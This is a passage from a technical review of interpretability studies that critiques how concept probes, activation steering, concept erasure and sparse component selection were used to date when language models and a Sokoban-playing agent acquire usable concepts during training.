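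This makes the late date more puzzling. In OLMo-2 1B, a labelled probe passed 70% for sentiment by step 2,000, with pairs that differed in a single adjective. A labelled probe would probably also distinguish "anger" from "sadness" early in CrystalCoder's training. The scores may have resembled noise because of how PCA estimated the direction.

She and colleagues take every difference from the positive text to the negative one and don't describe reversing any pairs. If their PCA routine centred these differences, it would have removed the shift that all the pairs share. Suppose the average hidden states for anger, sadness and happiness are $a$, $s$ and $p$, and half of the angry texts have sad partners while the other half have happy ones. The differences are then $a-s$ and $a-p$. Subtracting their average leaves

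$$\pm\tfrac12(p-s),$$

which is a direction between happiness and sadness, with no anger in it.

This probably did not happen at the late checkpoints, where adding the anger direction produced angry replies. She and colleagues also report that mean differences can give similar heatmaps of the scores. (Their "K-means" alternative is itself a mean difference.) But neither observation shows that PCA found the right direction at early checkpoints, where steering failed.

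They also don't state how they chose the sign of the principal component. With the wrong sign, adding the vector would make the replies less angry, and a steerable checkpoint would look unsteerable. They don't state how they scaled the heatmap values either, and the paper doesn't link to code that could settle both questions.

A raw inner product has no upper limit, so a score of 0.8 means little unless we know how it was scaled. Suppose the raw scores at four checkpoints are 1, 2, 10 and 40. Dividing by the highest gives 0.03, 0.05, 0.25 and 1, and the first two would look almost blank on a heatmap even if the concept were perfectly readable there. Raw scores also grow with the norm of the hidden states, which could raise them at later checkpoints and in higher layers. The heatmaps don't show separate scores for texts with and without the emotion, or the spread within each group.

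### Why steering may have failed early in training

A base model continues text instead of answering a user. When She and colleagues gave one an insult, it wrote about a new song by a band from New Zealand. The steering test therefore required some fine-tuning, but this means the curve reflects both what each checkpoint had learned in pretraining and how much it then learned from brief training on dialogue. An early checkpoint may have represented anger adequately but still been poor at conversation.

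The amount of fine-tuning is unclear. The paper describes one pass through a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the listed settings of 260 updates on batches of four 512-token sequences come to about half a million. Fine-tuning changed accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than three percentage points at each of 15 checkpoints, but we can't infer from this how much it changed the representation of emotions.

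She and colleagues repeated the scoring for the question sets with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower. They attribute the rising scores to pretraining and say that fine-tuning enhances the effect. Computing the scores before fine-tuning as well would check this more directly, and it is feasible because reading a hidden state doesn't require the model to hold a conversation.

She and colleagues give a steering strength of 40 for all experiments in their method section, but report in the limitations section that the most pronounced effects came at about 10 for the Crystal models and 3 for Amber. They chose these values by repeated testing and did not investigate why they differed. Using the same strength throughout training can also mean a different intervention at each checkpoint. If the hidden states grew from a length of 20 to a length of 100 during training, an added vector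 of length 40 would be twice their length at first and less than half of it later. A fairer test would set the strength as a fraction of the hidden states' average length, or try several strengths at every checkpoint.

The number of layers also matters, because each addition carries forward into later layers. The paper gives sample replies to the same insult from CrystalChat, the chat model made from the final CrystalCoder checkpoint. The table summarises the replies at strength 40.

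| Final layers changed | Happiness | Sadness | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | Not sad | Not angry |
| 5 | Not happy | – | Rude |
| 7 | Not happy | Not sad | Abusive |
| 11 | Clearly happy | Regretful | – |

The individual headings in the anger examples say "sadness", apparently by mistake. The examples are single replies, so they can't establish exact thresholds, but they suggest that anger needs less steering strength than sadness even in the finished model. If so, testing both at the same strength could make anger seem to become steerable first even if the two directions developed at the same rate. The insult may also make anger easier to elicit, because an angry reply to it is more natural than a surprised or happy one.

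ChatGPT rated the intensity of each reply. Every grading prompt included CrystalChat's own steered reply as an example of a 10 out of 10, so replies score higher if they resemble the finished model's. The scale also differs between emotions, because even a mildly sad steered reply would define a 10 for sadness. People could instead rate the replies from all checkpoints in random order, without such an example. The set should include replies steered with random vectors of the same length.

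The question sets avoid the grading problem, since the answers are either right or wrong. On these sets, steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later. She and colleagues caution that they can confirm steerability only in the later stages, because pretraining could account for earlier improvements. A random-vector control would be useful too. If the model chooses the first option too often, for instance, a vector that happens to reduce this bias could raise accuracy without making the model any better at identifying the true answer.

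### Whether the scores predict steerability

The study also proposes three indicators that could reveal when a concept becomes steerable without testing any replies.

The most specific evidence concerns the largest jump in the ID score between neighbouring layers, $I_l - I_{l-1}$. For each question set, She and colleagues compared the checkpoint with the largest jump to the point where steering began to improve accuracy, both given as percentages of pretraining.

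| Question set | Largest jump | Steering improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 63% | 65% |
| RACE | 93% | 90% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy | 100% | 98% |

The dates agree closely, but three of the four pairs fall in the last tenth of training. If the hidden-state vectors get longer during training, that alone would tend to put the largest jump near the end, so OpenBookQA is the only informative case. The precision of the dates is also doubtful, because the 15 checkpoints listed for the fine-tuning comparison are mostly between four and eight percentage points apart and don't include 65%, 93%, 98% or 99%. The largest jump is also of limited use as an early warning, because it came after steering had begun to work for RACE and ARC-Easy, and nobody can identify it until the run is over.

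Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread across the layers. The method divides each layer's score by the sum of all the scores and computes

$$E=-\sum_{l}\tilde I_l\log\tilde I_l,\qquad \tilde I_l=\frac{I_l}{\sum_k I_k}.$$

With 32 layers, the entropy is 3.47 if every layer has the same score, whether that score is 0.01 or 0.9. If only some layers share a score and the rest have zero, the entropy is 2.30 for ten layers and 3.22 for 25. She et al. found that entropy started high, fell as the higher layers began to score well, and rose slightly as more layers joined them. A high value can therefore come from a very early checkpoint or a very late one. The formula also fails when a score is negative, and we would expect many negative scores while the scores resemble noise.

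The cosine similarity between directions at different checkpoints dropped suddenly in layer 28 at about the time steerability emerged. The direction could have changed, but a reversed sign or PCA switching to a different source of variation could also explain the drop.

She and colleagues fairly describe these measures as heuristic cues. Scores and steerability both rose during training, as did many other properties of the model, so their correlation over time is weak evidence that one depends on the other. Comparing concepts at the same checkpoint would be more informative, and the study does this for six emotions. The emotions that became steerable earlier also tended to show the drop in cosine earlier, but differences in steering strength, prompt and grading scale also affect this comparison.

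### Steering a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) provide the missing control with random vectors. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Planning ahead helps because a box pushed into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given an explicit model of the game or a planning procedure.

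The network has three layers, and each holds a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these vectors to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both concepts have five classes, the four directions and "never". The probe for a square uses only that square's vector and has 160 weights, yet it did far better than probes that used the visible board.

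Bush and colleagues then added the probe's weight vectors to the network's activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the player chose the short route. They added the vector for "never" at the squares along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the player then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates for the probe's vectors and for random vectors of similar length.

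| Layer | Player's path, probe | Player's path, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked about 30% of the time in five of the six cases, perhaps because any disturbance on the short path can turn the player away from it. Their success rate had standard deviations of up to 38 points across five sets of vectors, so a single random vector would be a poor control. The probe's vectors did much better at every layer, although their advantage for the box's route in layer 1 was only 25 points.

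The strength of the intervention mattered here too, with success falling when it was too low or too high. Bush and colleagues suggest that very strong interventions push the activations outside their normal range. Adding vectors at more squares helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. This supports testing a range of strengths before concluding that an early checkpoint can't be steered.

These results are better evidence of use than a change in the tone of a reply, because the player carried out a specific alternative plan over a whole level and probes showed that the plan in the network's activations had changed too. Strictly, though, adding a vector shows only that later computation responds to it. Bush and colleagues also found evidence without adding any vectors. When they made the player wait five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later moves better with each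 round of computation, as we would expect if the network were refining a plan.

They also tested a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. At each one, they measured the probes' scores and counted how many extra levels the player solved if it had to wait five steps first. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the player benefited reliably from waiting only once the probes could read the concepts fairly well.

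As in the emotion study, both measures could rise together because the network was improving. The labels also change between checkpoints, since they record what the network goes on to do. Its wandering early in training is probably harder to predict than its efficient routes later, so the probe's score could rise even if the network represented its next moves no more clearly. Fitting probes to the visible board alone at every checkpoint would show how large this effect is. The interventions used the fully trained network, so they don't show when the concepts began to influence its moves.

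### Erasing a concept

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers can remove the concept from the model's representation and measure how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with properties such as part of speech, passing the altered representation to the layer that predicts words. If the model uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse. They found that high probe accuracy didn't mean that the model used the property for its main task, and they reinterpreted earlier claims about what the different layers of BERT contribute.

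If $v$ has length 1, erasing that direction from a hidden state means subtracting its projection:

$$h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Erasing one direction may not remove the concept. In the earlier example, where the hidden states are $(c+u,\ u)$ and $u$ is noise, erasing the probe's direction, $(1,-1)$, leaves a number proportional to $c+2u$, from which a new probe would still classify 57% of texts correctly. Erasing the mean difference, $(1,0)$, leaves only $u$, so the concept is gone. With real hidden states, researchers can train a new probe after each erasure and repeat until no probe succeeds.

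Erasing any direction also removes other information. If a researcher has to erase 100 of BERT's 768 dimensions to stop a probe from detecting part of speech, the model's predictions may get worse whatever those dimensions represent, so the decline should be compared with the decline from erasing 100 random directions. Random directions are an imperfect control, because a probe's directions may contain much more of the variation in the hidden states. A concept may also share its directions with something else the model uses. If angry texts contain more exclamation marks, erasing anger could worsen the prediction of punctuation.

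If erasing a concept doesn't change the measured outputs, the result is also hard to interpret. The model may not use the concept, or it may hold a second copy in a form the probe missed. It may also use the concept only for outputs the researcher didn't measure. For example, a model could make no use of the concept of anger when predicting the next word of a recipe but depend on it when answering a complaint.

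The same method could show when a model starts to use a concept. Erasing anger at every checkpoint of CrystalCoder, with random directions as a control, would test whether the model depended on it before steering first worked, at 68% of training. Unlike steering, erasure doesn't require the researcher to choose a strength.

### How much of a layer the predictions need

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied what a model uses by looking for a small part of a layer's activity that is enough to preserve the model's predictions, rather than by erasing one named concept. They tested three sizes of Pythia, OLMo-1B, and three models that learn by filling in missing words, each at eight checkpoints and six layers.

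They worked with the output of a layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately and adds its result to the hidden state. At every checkpoint, they split this output into several hundred components using one of four matrix methods, including singular value decomposition. They gave each component a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and rebuilt the output as

$$\hat a = b+\sum_i z_i\,u_i\,v_i,$$

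where $v_i$ is the component's direction, $u_i$ is its size for the current text and $b$ is a constant. They then chose the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal L(z)+0.001\sum_i z_i.$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ was the error in rebuilding the activations in one version and the change in the model's predictions in another. Finally, they put the rebuilt output back into the model and tested it on new texts.

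| What the weights had to preserve | Components kept | Change in predictions, as a share of the original loss | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.37 points |
| A direct readout from the layer | 83.4% | 1.4% | 0.47 points |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.80 points |

The figures are medians over the seven models, and two components with weights of 0.5 count as one. For the direct readout, Bernas and colleagues trained a linear map from the layer to the model's own output layer, skipping everything in between. The contrast between 83.4% and 6.6% therefore suggests that much of the information a simple readout can extract from a layer makes little difference to the model's predictions.

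They explain how this is possible with a local approximation. If rebuilding the activations leaves an error $\Delta$, the change in the predictions is about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta,$$

where $G$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. An error of 3 in a direction with sensitivity 0.01 changes the predictions by 0.045. An error of only 0.5 in a direction with sensitivity 4 changes them by 0.5, or 11 times as much.

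MLP blocks add to the hidden state, so everything that earlier layers put there remains available when one block's output changes. The 6.6% figure therefore does not mean that the models ignore 93% of what they represent. The rebuilt activations were also very poor, with a median error of 0.96 on a scale where replacing every activation with the average gives 1. In many cases, the predictions didn't depend much on the block that was changed. The last column of the next table gives the share of cases in which no component kept a weight above one half.

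| Model | Kept for activations | Kept for predictions | No component above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 84.2% | 46.6% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 75.2% | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 64.9% | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| OLMo-1B | 20.8% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| EuroBERT-210M | 73.1% | 6.6% | 13.0% |
| EuroBERT-610M | 57.5% | 2.7% | 10.4% |
| ModernCamemBERT | 73.0% | 0.8% | 31.2% |

The percentages also depend on the penalty of 0.001 per component, which affects each loss differently. A component that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.002 is kept, while one that changes the predictions by only 0.0005 is dropped. Larger models have more candidate components, so the total penalty for keeping them all is 0.257 in Pythia-70M but 1.025 in OLMo-1B, which may partly explain why OLMo kept so few. In 93% of matched comparisons between the activation and prediction versions, the version that kept fewer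 components also changed the predictions more. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the versions at a single penalty and not at equal accuracy.

Despite its title, the study doesn't show when any concept came into use, and Bernas and colleagues caution against reading its curves as onset times. The components have no labels, and the researchers computed them afresh at each checkpoint without matching them to earlier ones. Most of the models also have few early checkpoints. For OLMo-1B, the second one comes at step 195,000, long after the first few thousand steps in which many concepts become readable in other models. Using the selected components also changed the predictions more at later checkpoints in Pythia and OLMo, but less in EuroBERT-210M.
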